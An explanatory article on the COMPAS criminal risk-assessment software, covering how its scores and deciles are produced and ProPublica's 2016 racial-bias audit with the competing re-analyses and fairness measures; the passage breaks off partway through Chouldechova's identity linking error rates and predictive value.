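# Racial bias in criminal risk scores: the COMPAS dispute and community involvement in auditing

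## How COMPAS produces a risk score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that scores people in the American criminal justice system on how likely they are to be arrested again. It is one of many risk assessment instruments, which are questionnaires or formulas that turn facts about a person, such as age, past arrests and employment, into a score for the chance of some future event. The event is most often recidivism, or reoffending, which researchers usually measure as a new arrest or charge within two years. Some instruments, and some COMPAS scales, predict violence or a missed court date instead. Nearly every US state and the federal system have adopted risk assessment in some form, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained*. COMPAS is known mainly for a charge of racial bias, which journalists supported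 with data in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016).

### Where a score enters a case

A person can receive several risk scores between arrest and the end of a sentence. Soon after the arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. That decision depends on whether the defendant is likely to return to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime, so Northpointe, the company that created COMPAS, built a separate Pretrial Release Risk scale from the records of felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. The scale predicts failure to appear and new felony arrests, according to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) lists drug history, employment status, time in the current neighbourhood and new arrests or charges while on pretrial release among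 the inputs to a revised version.

Counties do not always use the COMPAS scale designed for the decision they are making. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, object that officials there used a score intended for parole to make pretrial release decisions.

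After a conviction, the judge may receive a presentence investigation report, a background document on the defendant that can include a COMPAS score. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers this use. Its definition of "evidence based sentencing" focuses on recommending programmes that might lower a person's risk, which is a narrower purpose than deciding the length of a prison sentence.

Prisons and jails then classify the people they hold. In Michigan, a prisoner's security level helps determine how freely they can move, how closely staff watch them and whether they can get vocational training or higher education (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*). Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, describes the process at a New Mexico jail. Booking staff choose a temporary cell without COMPAS.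 Within 72 hours, trained staff run COMPAS and place the person in one of nine custody levels. They may override its recommendation for any of 14 approved reasons, and did so in about 4.8 per cent of cases. The outcome of interest here is misconduct inside the jail, so a validation of this use provides little evidence about rearrest.

Parole boards and probation agencies use scores to set the terms of supervision. Their tools typically pair a risk component with a needs component, which measures the need for services such as drug treatment (Brenner, 2020, *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*). In Wisconsin, agents use the COMPAS risk level to help decide how closely to supervise someone in the community and how to respond to violations. The state's prisons use it to help decide reclassification and access to programmes.

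### History and current users

Northpointe developed COMPAS in 1998 and later revised it. The company drew the reference data for its scores from more than 30,000 assessments that prison, parole, jail and probation sites conducted between January 2004 and November 2005. In 2017 Northpointe merged with other justice technology firms and took the name equivant, but it kept the old name for the software. Its *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) describes COMPAS Core as one module of the "Northpointe Suite", which also has modules for pretrial services, jails, prisons, probation and parole.

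It is hard to establish who uses COMPAS in 2026. Severson repeats a common description of it as a tool used in hundreds of jurisdictions, but the sources for that figure date from 2009 and 2019. Wisconsin is the best-documented current user. Staff there completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025, and the state spent about $1.16 million on the software, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The Bernalillo County jail is another current user, based on Severson's January 2026 study. Broward County was using COMPAS when a Florida State University team produced its *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021).

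Current use of COMPAS is less clear elsewhere. California's prisons supplied some of Northpointe's largest validation samples around 2010. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported in June that when the state listed its automated systems in 2026, it named its own California Static Risk Assessment as its prison risk tool. Some California agencies may still use COMPAS. Michigan's prison system, another early COMPAS site, planned to begin testing a new classification system on 1 December 2026, with technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz.

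### From questionnaire to raw score

A full COMPAS assessment has 137 items. Some come from official records, such as age at first arrest. Others come from an interview or from the person's own answers, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage or whether the person's mother was ever arrested. The software groups the items into scales, 41 of them in the 2012 edition, with names like Criminal Involvement, Substance Abuse and Social Isolation. Agencies can switch scales on and off, so two people assessed with COMPAS may have answered different sets of questions.

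The recidivism scores don't use most of this material. A 2018 research article described the tool as using 137 inputs. In its reply, *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the great majority of the items measure needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". The objection is fair, but a single input can itself be a scale built from many questions. According to Northpointe's guide, the General Recidivism Risk scale draws on 25 items.

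Published accounts of those inputs differ slightly. Northpointe names criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency as the primary factors. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) concluded from the company's documentation that the inputs are three subscales (Criminal Involvement, Substance Abuse and Vocational/Educational problems), the person's current age and their age at first arrest.

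For the Violent Recidivism Risk scale, Northpointe has published a formula. With a subscript on each weight to show that the weights can differ, it reads:

Violent risk score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The last three terms are scales, which together draw on up to 26 questionnaire items. "Noncompliance" refers to failures under earlier supervision. The minus signs mean that being older, or having been older at first arrest, lowers the score. Northpointe set the size of each weight by how strongly that factor was associated with new offences against persons in its study data. The weights are secret, and the company has since called this version of the formula informal.

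Northpointe built the general scale in a similar way, using a sample of people at presentence or probation intake. According to the company's list of answers for prospective users, the outcome was any misdemeanour or felony arrest within two years. The company compares the method to car insurance. Based on its experience with many drivers, an insurer can charge a young man with poor credit a high premium even though he has never had an accident.

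A person with a serious history of violence can get a low violent risk score, which surprised probation officers often enough that Northpointe devoted several pages to it. In one example, a 51-year-old man has a top-decile history of violence, including arrests for assault, domestic violence and a weapons offence. He was first arrested at 33 and has no history of noncompliance, and his violent risk score falls in decile 3, which is low. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, the same record would put him in decile 8, which is high. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision can score medium or high without any arrest for violence. The violent score excludes the current offence because Northpointe found that it did not help predict violent recidivism in general. For domestic and sexual assault, where the current offence does matter, the company recommends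 separate instruments.

The line between risk and needs is also less clear than Northpointe's reply to its critics implied. The formula for violent recidivism includes a term for vocational and educational problems, which Northpointe lists among the need scales in its guide, even though it wrote in the same guide, "We do not use the need scales to directly predict recidivism."

### From raw score to decile

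The formula produces a raw score that is hard to interpret on its own. In Northpointe's reference data, raw scores for general recidivism ranged from −2.84 to 1.87. The software therefore compares each raw score with those of a norm group, a sample of people already in the justice system. Northpointe sorts the norm group's scores from lowest to highest and divides them into ten parts of roughly equal size, called deciles. A person whose raw score would fall in the lowest decile gets a 1, and one in the highest gets a 10. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, although some jurisdictions move the thresholds.

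On the published cut-points for the composite norm group, a general recidivism score of −0.45 falls in decile 4, which is labeled low risk, and a score of −0.35 falls in decile 5, which is labeled medium. Decile 10 runs from 0.6 to 1.9, more than six times the width of decile 5, so two people in decile 10 can differ far more in raw score than two people just on either side of the line between low and medium.

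A decile is a rank within the norm group, not a probability, so an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of rearrest. A 4 means that about 30 per cent of the norm group scored as less risky and 60 per cent as more risky. Northpointe warns that if a norm group consisted of highly violent people, a low decile for violence would not necessarily indicate a low risk.

A person's score therefore depends heavily on the norm group, which the agency chooses. The 2012 edition offered eight: prison and parole, jail, probation and a composite of these, each in a male and a female version. By default a woman's score ranks her against other women, so a man and a woman with identical raw scores can receive different deciles. Wisconsin at first used Northpointe's composite group. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* compared that group with 17,593 assessments from the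 state's own community supervision and 3,546 from its prisons. The state switched to Wisconsin norms on 25 January 2016, according to the department's memo *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). A person who gave the same answers before and after that date could have received different scores.

### Why scores can differ by race without race as an input

The published inputs do not include race, and Northpointe does not rank people within racial groups. Average scores can still differ by race because several of the inputs also differ by race.

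Suppose two boys shoplift at 16. Police arrest one, but a shopkeeper sends the other home. At 30, both are arrested for the same offence. The first man gets a higher violent risk score because the formula subtracts less for a first arrest at 16 than for one at 30, even before counting anything his earlier arrest adds elsewhere. If police arrest teenagers of one race more readily than teenagers of another, this will create a gap in average scores between the groups. Unequal schooling or hiring can also create a gap, through the vocational and educational scale. Real differences in offending would create one too, as would differences in age, since a group with more young people will score higher on average even if everyone of a given age is treated the same. A gap in average scores is not enough to identify which of these caused it.

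### Comparing scores with outcomes

Researchers test how well a score predicts by comparing it with what people later did, or at least with what the police recorded. The table below uses invented data to show 200 defendants by COMPAS band and whether they reoffended within two years.

| Band | Defendants | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Medium (5–7) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
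| High (8–10) | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group recorded as reoffending, here 80 of 200, or 40 per cent. It depends heavily on what counts as reoffending. Of the people who left Wisconsin's prisons in the year to June 2022, 43.7 per cent were arrested again within two years, but only 28.3 per cent were convicted of a new offence.

The next three measures require a single cutoff score. ProPublica combined the medium and high bands and called everyone with a score of 5 or more "higher risk". By that definition, the table has 80 higher-risk defendants, of whom 50 reoffended and 30 did not.

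The false positive rate is the share labelled higher risk among people who did not reoffend (30 of 120, or 25 per cent). The false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among people who did reoffend (30 of 80, or 37.5 per cent). Positive predictive value is the share who reoffended among people labelled higher risk (50 of 80, or 62.5 per cent). The 30 people wrongly labelled higher risk affect both the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, since they are 25 per cent of those who did not reoffend and 37.5 per cent of those labelled higher risk.

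Changing the cutoff changes all three numbers. If only scores of 8 to 10 counted as higher risk, the false positive rate would drop to 10 of 120, about 8 per cent, and positive predictive value would rise to 75 per cent. But the false negative rate would rise to 62.5 per cent, because 50 of the 80 reoffenders would be labelled low risk.

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Suppose the 40 defendants in the high band comprise 24 from group A and 16 from group B. If 18 of the 24 and 12 of the 16 reoffended, the rate is 75 per cent in each group, and the band is calibrated. If the figures were 21 and 9, the total would still be 30 out of 40, but a high score would correspond to a reoffending rate of 88 per cent in group A and 56 per cent in group B.

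The last measure, AUC (area under the curve), doesn't use a dividing line. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. The table has 80 × 120 = 9,600 such pairs. The reoffender is in the higher band in 5,100 of them, the two tie in 3,400, and the non-reoffender is higher in 1,100. The AUC is therefore (5,100 + 1,700) ÷ 9,600, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

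That is close to what Northpointe has reported for the real tool, whose published AUCs range from 0.65 to 0.74 across seven samples from Michigan, New York and California. The company describes values of 0.70 and above as moderate to strong. However, an AUC from a small group is unreliable. In 2008 Fass and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of COMPAS varied widely by ethnicity. Northpointe replied that the study had outcomes for only 276 people and that just one of its white subjects had reoffended. If so, an AUC for the white group would depend entirely on how that person's score ranked within the group.

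A scale can also have a respectable AUC and be poorly calibrated, since AUC depends only on the order of the scores. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, found this when it checked the COMPAS recidivism scale on people on probation. The AUC was 0.68 for people with penal-law offences and for those with vehicle and traffic offences, but the scale somewhat underestimated the likelihood of rearrest for certain penal-law cases and substantially overestimated it for certain traffic cases.

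## ProPublica's audit and the re-analyses of the same records

The accusation that COMPAS is biased against Black people rests on records from a single Florida county. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made it in *Machine Bias*, a story published on 23 May 2016 by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. ProPublica also put its data and calculations online, so COMPAS's developer and outside researchers could work from the same files. They mostly reproduced its numbers and argued about which ones mattered. Three years after the story, an economist reported a serious mistake in the main file.

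### How ProPublica assembled its records

Few studies had tested whether risk scores worked differently for different racial groups. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk assessment methods with Jay Singh in 2013, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of American research on the question. The largest study since then, by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, covered about 34,000 federal offenders. They found higher average scores among Black offenders but concluded that bias was not the reason. ProPublica took its main method from a much smaller study, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had counted classification errors by race among 532 men in a work-release programme. Lowenkamp later became one of ProPublica's critics, and part of the COMPAS dispute is about which of these two approaches is the better way to look for bias.

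The reporters chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and falls under Florida's strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They set aside scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. To find out what those people did next, they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They added jail and prison records so they could subtract time spent incarcerated.

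ProPublica matched scores to court records by first name, last name and date of birth. Mistyped names and birth dates produced some false matches. ProPublica found errors in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases, a rate of 3.75 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points either way. It did not break these errors down by race, so they could have widened or narrowed the racial gaps it reported, but they are too few to have created gaps of 20 percentage points.

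ProPublica defined reoffending as a new criminal charge that led to a jail booking and was for an offence committed after the one that prompted the COMPAS assessment. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for missing court. For violent reoffending, it used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. It counted reoffending within two years, a window taken from Northpointe's own guide, and used the sheriff's office's racial categories.

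### Error rates for Black and white defendants

ProPublica's best-known result comes from 7,214 people it treated as having two years of follow-up. The table gives ProPublica's counts for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| Group and outcome | Low risk (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
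| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 44.8 per cent. The rate for white defendants was 23.5 per cent (349 of 1,488). False negatives were more common among white defendants. Of the 966 white defendants who reoffended, 461 had a low-risk label, a rate of 47.7 per cent, compared with 28.0 per cent for Black defendants (532 of 1,901).

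The same counts give the positive predictive value, which is the share of defendants labelled higher-risk who reoffended. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with that label, 1,369 (63 per cent) reoffended, compared with 505 of the 854 white defendants (59 per cent). The label was therefore right slightly more often for Black defendants, even though Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have received it as white defendants who also did not reoffend.

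The violent score had a similar racial pattern and was much less accurate. Among people with no new violent offence, 38 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among those who did commit one, 38 per cent of Black and 63 per cent of white defendants had been rated low risk. Only 21 per cent of Black and 17 per cent of white defendants with a higher-risk label went on to commit a violent offence. This is partly because only 736 of the 6,454 people in this analysis had a new violent charge, so a label that covered almost a third of the group had to be wrong about most of the people who received it.

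ProPublica also tested how well the general score ranked people, using a Cox model, which tracks how long each person goes before reoffending. The method can include people with less than two years of follow-up, so the analysis covered 10,314 defendants. People with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low scores, compared with 5.6 times in an earlier study by Northpointe. The concordance index, a version of the AUC for this kind of data, was 62.5 per cent for white defendants and 62.3 per cent for Black defendants.

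### The "45 percent more likely" figure

A racial gap in scores might only reflect differences in age or criminal record, so ProPublica tried to account for these with a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The regression estimated how the odds of a higher-risk label (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were related to each of six characteristics when the others were held fixed: race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within the next two years.

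The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms of odds ratios, so Black defendants had e^0.477, or 1.61, times the odds of a higher-risk label that otherwise similar white defendants had. The published figure of 45 per cent compares probabilities, and converting odds to probabilities requires a starting point. ProPublica used the model's baseline, a white man between 25 and 45 who was charged with a felony, had no prior offences and did not reoffend. The model's constant, −1.526, gives him odds of 0.217, or a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher-risk label. Multiplying those odds by 1.61 gives 0.350, or a 25.9 per cent chance for a Black man with the same characteristics. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45, which is the published 45 per cent increase.

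The ratio is different for other defendants. If both men are under 25 and reoffend, the model's predicted chance of a higher-risk label is 61.5 per cent for the white man and 72.0 per cent for the Black man. The Black man is 17 per cent more likely to get the label, even though the odds ratio is still 1.61. ProPublica's 45 per cent figure describes a low-scoring reference case, although its statement that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score reads as a claim about defendants in general.

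The figure for violent risk comes from the same calculation. The coefficient of 0.659 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.93, which raises the chance of a higher-risk label from that model's baseline of 9.6 per cent to 17.0 per cent, a relative increase of 77 per cent.

ProPublica controlled for future reoffending, but it is harder to say what this achieved. Northpointe objected that the regression used later events to predict an earlier score. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that they were testing whether a racial gap in scores remained among people who were otherwise alike, including in later reoffending, and were not trying to predict reoffending.

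The racial gap in scores that remains after the regression's controls is weak evidence of bias. Suppose that one man has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and another has a 20 per cent chance, and that neither does. An accurate tool would have scored the first man higher, but the regression treats their outcomes as equal because it records only whether each man reoffended. If more Black than white defendants resemble the first man, the coefficient for race can be positive even when every score matches the person's real risk. The other controls reduce this problem only to the extent that they capture risk, and they are cruder than COMPAS's inputs. The regression uses three age bands where COMPAS uses exact age, and it omits age at first arrest, drug use and employment. It does show that differences in the characteristics it controls for don't account for the whole gap.

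In the same regression, women were 19 per cent more likely than men to get a higher general score. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men with high scores. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, which the regression alone could not have shown. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

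### Northpointe's reply and ProPublica's answer

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a 37-page report by its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, who worked from ProPublica's data.

They first pointed out that the base rate of reoffending was 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. If one group reoffends more often, an accurate score will put more of its members in the upper bands, including some who turn out not to reoffend. They also found that the general score ranked people equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.69 for each.

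Third, Northpointe wanted to count errors among people with a given label, because a judge knows a defendant's score but not what the defendant will do. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, the label was wrong for 37 per cent of Black and 41 per cent of white defendants. Among those labelled low-risk, it was wrong for 35 per cent of Black and 29 per cent of white defendants. Both differences run the opposite way from those ProPublica had reported. The company argued that ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company's web page on the dispute, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

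ProPublica stood by its findings, and on some technical points it had the stronger argument. Northpointe had objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied that it had also done the analysis counting only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk, and the relative gap grew. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 16 per cent of Black defendants had a high score, compared with 5 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe had also suggested that different defendants might have been ranked against different norm groups. ProPublica replied that it had used the low, medium and high labels that the defendants received. It admitted one error, overlapping time periods for four of the 10,985 people in a survival analysis, and said that removing them would not change the results.

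ProPublica also misread its own table when it stated in its general reply that 45 per cent of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent had been labelled higher risk. The share of Black defendants with that label who did not reoffend was 37 per cent.

A second slip concerns likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score should change the estimated odds of reoffending. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica wrongly concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The odds of reoffending given a higher score are the odds before the score is known multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In ProPublica's own counts, the initial odds for white defendants were 966 to 1,488, or 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23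 gives 1.45, a 59 per cent chance of reoffending. For Black defendants they were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, or 63 per cent. A higher score raised the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their initial odds were lower.

ProPublica also compared the share of defendants labelled higher-risk with the share who reoffended. COMPAS gave that label to 59 per cent of Black defendants, of whom 51 per cent as a group reoffended, while the figures for white defendants were 35 and 39 per cent. The reporters concluded that the tool overestimated risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. That conclusion depends heavily on the cutoff. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as higher-risk, about 27 per cent of Black and 11 per cent of white defendants get the label, and the tool seems to underestimate risk for both groups.

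### The rejoinder from criminal justice researchers

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a harsher critique, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in the journal *Federal Probation* that September. They re-analysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and found no evidence of racial bias in the predictions. They wrote that they did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They feared that a faulty study would discredit risk assessment in general at a time when it might help to reduce imprisonment.

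One of their objections was that Northpointe had not designed the recidivism scales for defendants awaiting trial. Like the similar complaint by Rudin and colleagues, this is a fair criticism of Broward County but a weaker one of the audit, since measuring the effects of a county's use of a tool requires studying the people the county uses it on.

They also objected to merging the three risk bands into two, and recommended drawing the line in both possible places. Doing so largely confirmed ProPublica's result. With medium and high scores together, the false positive rates were 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants. With high scores alone, the rates were 14 and 5 per cent, which they described as a somewhat different pattern. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio between the groups rises from about two to about three.

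Flores and colleagues' criticism of the Cox model is stronger. ProPublica found that white defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Flores and colleagues replied that a threshold of 0.001 would be more appropriate in a sample of more than 10,000, where even trivial differences can pass the usual test. The smaller ratio is also poor evidence that Black defendants' high scores were undeserved. It is smaller mainly because Black defendants with low scores reoffended at a rate about 32 per cent higher than white defendants with low scores. ProPublica noted that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every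 score band.

Flores and colleagues used a standard method from educational and psychological testing instead of comparing error rates. The method checks whether the same score predicts the same outcome in each group. The results can be drawn as a line for each group, with the score along the bottom and the rate of reoffending up the side. A steeper line means the score better separates people who reoffend from people who don't in that group. If one group's line lies above the other's, people in that group reoffend more often than people in the other group with the same score, so the score underestimates their risk.

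For general reoffending, the lines for Black and white defendants were almost the same. The odds of reoffending rose by 30 per cent with each additional decile, and the slope did not differ measurably by race. With score, age and sex held constant, Black defendants' odds of reoffending were 9 per cent higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. The reoffending rates for Black and white defendants were 35 and 29 per cent in the low-score band, 56 and 53 per cent in the medium band, and 75 and 73 per cent in the high band.

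The results for the violent score are less certain than Flores and colleagues' summary suggests. In the high band, 47 per cent of Black defendants and 38 per cent of white defendants had a new violent arrest. With score, age and sex held constant, the odds of such an arrest were 24 per cent higher for Black defendants. Flores and colleagues treated this difference as insignificant. By their published fit statistics, however, adding race improved the model enough to be significant at the conventional 5 per cent level, though not at the 0.001 level they had urged ProPublica to use. If the difference is real, the violent score underestimated violent rearrests among Black defendants relative to white defendants.

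This kind of test can detect a score that means different things for different groups, but it is not designed to detect a gap in false positive rates. A passing result therefore does not refute ProPublica's main finding.

### Comparing people with exactly the same score

The higher-risk category covers six scores, and Black and white defendants were distributed differently across them. In Flores and colleagues' counts, 46 per cent of the Black defendants in that category had a score of 8 or more, compared with 32 per cent of the white defendants. That difference alone could produce a small gap in predictive value, so it is better to check calibration one score at a time.

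*A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, *Washington Post*, October 2016) compared risk scores with reoffending for about 5,000 of ProPublica's defendants. Scores were strongly related to outcomes, with 81 per cent of people who scored 10 reoffending, against 22 per cent of those who scored 1. White and Black defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly equal rates. Among those who scored 7, for example, 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended.

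The four researchers also confirmed the gap ProPublica had found. Among defendants in their sample who did not reoffend, 42 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. They did not conclude that COMPAS was unbiased, because the formula was secret and police might arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct. If so, a score could match the arrest records closely and still be unfair.

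### The missing cutoff date

Northpointe and both groups of researchers had relied on a file that contained too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the problem by plotting the dates when people in the file received their scores. He is an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission but did the work independently of his job.

ProPublica's court records stopped on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for a full two years only if they had been scored by 1 April 2014. It should have dropped everyone scored after that date, but it dropped only those who had not reoffended. This left 998 reoffenders in the file who should have been removed. Without them, the file has 6,216 people, and the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

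The correction's effect on each disputed measure depends on how the measure is defined. The false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them, so the rate doesn't change. The false negative rate uses only reoffenders. It barely changes, because 38 per cent of the extra 998 had low scores, almost the same as the 37 per cent among the other reoffenders. Predictive value uses both reoffenders and people who did not reoffend, so removing reoffenders lowers it substantially. The percentages below come from the counts that Barenstein published for each group.

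| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4 | 42.8 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| False positive rate | 44.8 | 44.8 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| False negative rate | 28.0 | 27.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0 | 54.6 | 59.1 | 48.6 |

ProPublica's central finding therefore holds, but two of its other claims do not. It said that about 60 per cent of people with a higher-risk label reoffended, but the corrected figure for all defendants is 52 per cent. It also said that COMPAS underestimated the risk of white defendants, but in the corrected file 32 per cent of them had a higher-risk label and 30 per cent reoffended. Among Black defendants, the share with a higher-risk label exceeded the share who reoffended by 14 percentage points, up from 7 before the correction.

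The correction is awkward for Northpointe too. By the company's preferred measure, the higher-risk label was wrong for 45 per cent of the Black defendants who received it and 51 per cent of the white defendants, instead of 37 and 41. The gap in predictive value between the groups widens from about 4 points to 6, which is unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size. Some of that gap will come from differences in how the two groups' scores are spread within the higher-risk category. When Barenstein redrew earlier researchers' charts of reoffending at each score, the rates were lower throughout but the comparison between races looked much the same.

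The 6,172 people in ProPublica's main regression include the same surplus, and 45.5 per cent of them reoffended. Barenstein did not re-estimate that model, so the effect on the 45 per cent figure is unknown. The Cox models used the fuller file and do not have this flaw. Barenstein also found smaller problems. ProPublica dropped the last 756 people in its list for no apparent reason. It calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the date of the score, which made people seem older than they were. This matters because being under 25 had one of the largest effects in the regression. One of the two files on violent reoffending left out people whose new offences were all non-violent, instead of counting them as not having reoffended violently, which makes violent reoffending look more common than it was.

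### Hispanic defendants

ProPublica and its critics concentrated on Black and white defendants. Hamilton (2019), in *The Biased Algorithm*, used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. Among people with high general scores, 57 per cent of Hispanic defendants reoffended, against 75 per cent of non-Hispanic defendants, so a high score did not indicate the same risk for both groups. Flores and colleagues had found rates of 73 per cent for white defendants and 75 per cent for Black defendants, both well above the Hispanic rate.

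The score was also worse at distinguishing Hispanic defendants who reoffended from those who did not. Their reoffending rate was only slightly higher in the high band than in the medium band, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their AUCs were lower on both the general and violent scales. Hamilton then applied Flores and colleagues' slope-and-intercept method. On the general scale the slope was less steep for Hispanic defendants, so each extra point was associated with a smaller increase in reoffending. On the violent scale the slopes were similar but the Hispanic line was lower, so the score overestimated their risk. Controlling for age, sex and criminal record made little difference.

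Hamilton argues that COMPAS did worse at identifying Hispanic reoffenders on both ProPublica's measures and Northpointe's, so nobody has to choose between the two here. That is true of its accuracy, but not all the errors harmed Hispanic defendants. Only 14 per cent of Hispanic reoffenders had a high score, so most benefited from a mistake. Hispanic defendants also had lower average scores, and in ProPublica's regression they were less likely than comparable white defendants to be labelled higher risk. The clearest harm was to the small number with high scores, whom judges would have taken to be more dangerous than they were.

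The main weakness of this analysis is its small numbers. Subtracting the Black and white defendants from ProPublica's totals leaves 894 people in the general sample and 643 in the violent sample, and these include Asian, Native American and other defendants as well as Hispanic ones. Hamilton reports that violent reoffending among Hispanic defendants fell to zero at a score of 7, rose sharply at 8 and 9 and fell back to zero at 10, probably because only a handful of people received each score. The gap between 57 and 75 per cent is more reliable because each figure pools three scores, although the surplus of reoffenders that Barenstein found will have inflated both.

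### The numbers both sides accept

ProPublica and Northpointe never disagreed much about the counts. In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that about 60 per cent of higher-risk defendants of each race reoffended. It also accepted that more Black defendants would be expected in the higher-risk category, because as a group they were more likely to be arrested again, and answered, "That is true, but not the whole story." Northpointe did not deny that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have been labelled higher-risk. It called this "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out that a gap like the one ProPublica found is mathematically guaranteed when a score is calibrated and one group has a higher base rate.

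## Why the rival fairness measures cannot all be equal

The guarantee that Corbett-Davies and colleagues mentioned rests on two mathematical results, one about labels such as "higher risk" and one about scores, both published within a year of ProPublica's story. Together they show that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's exactly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers found that several definitions of a fair educational or employment test could not all hold at once.

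### An identity linking the measures

A label with two values sorts defendants into four cells.

| | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | True negatives (TN) | False positives (FP) |
| Reoffended | False negatives (FN) | True positives (TP) |

The base rate, the two error rates and the positive predictive value (PPV) are all ratios calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so they cannot vary independently. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the equation that connects them.

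Take N defendants with a base rate of p, so that pN of them reoffend. Taking out the false negatives leaves TP = pN × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. Among people labelled higher risk, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing FP by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR), and N cancels:

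FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

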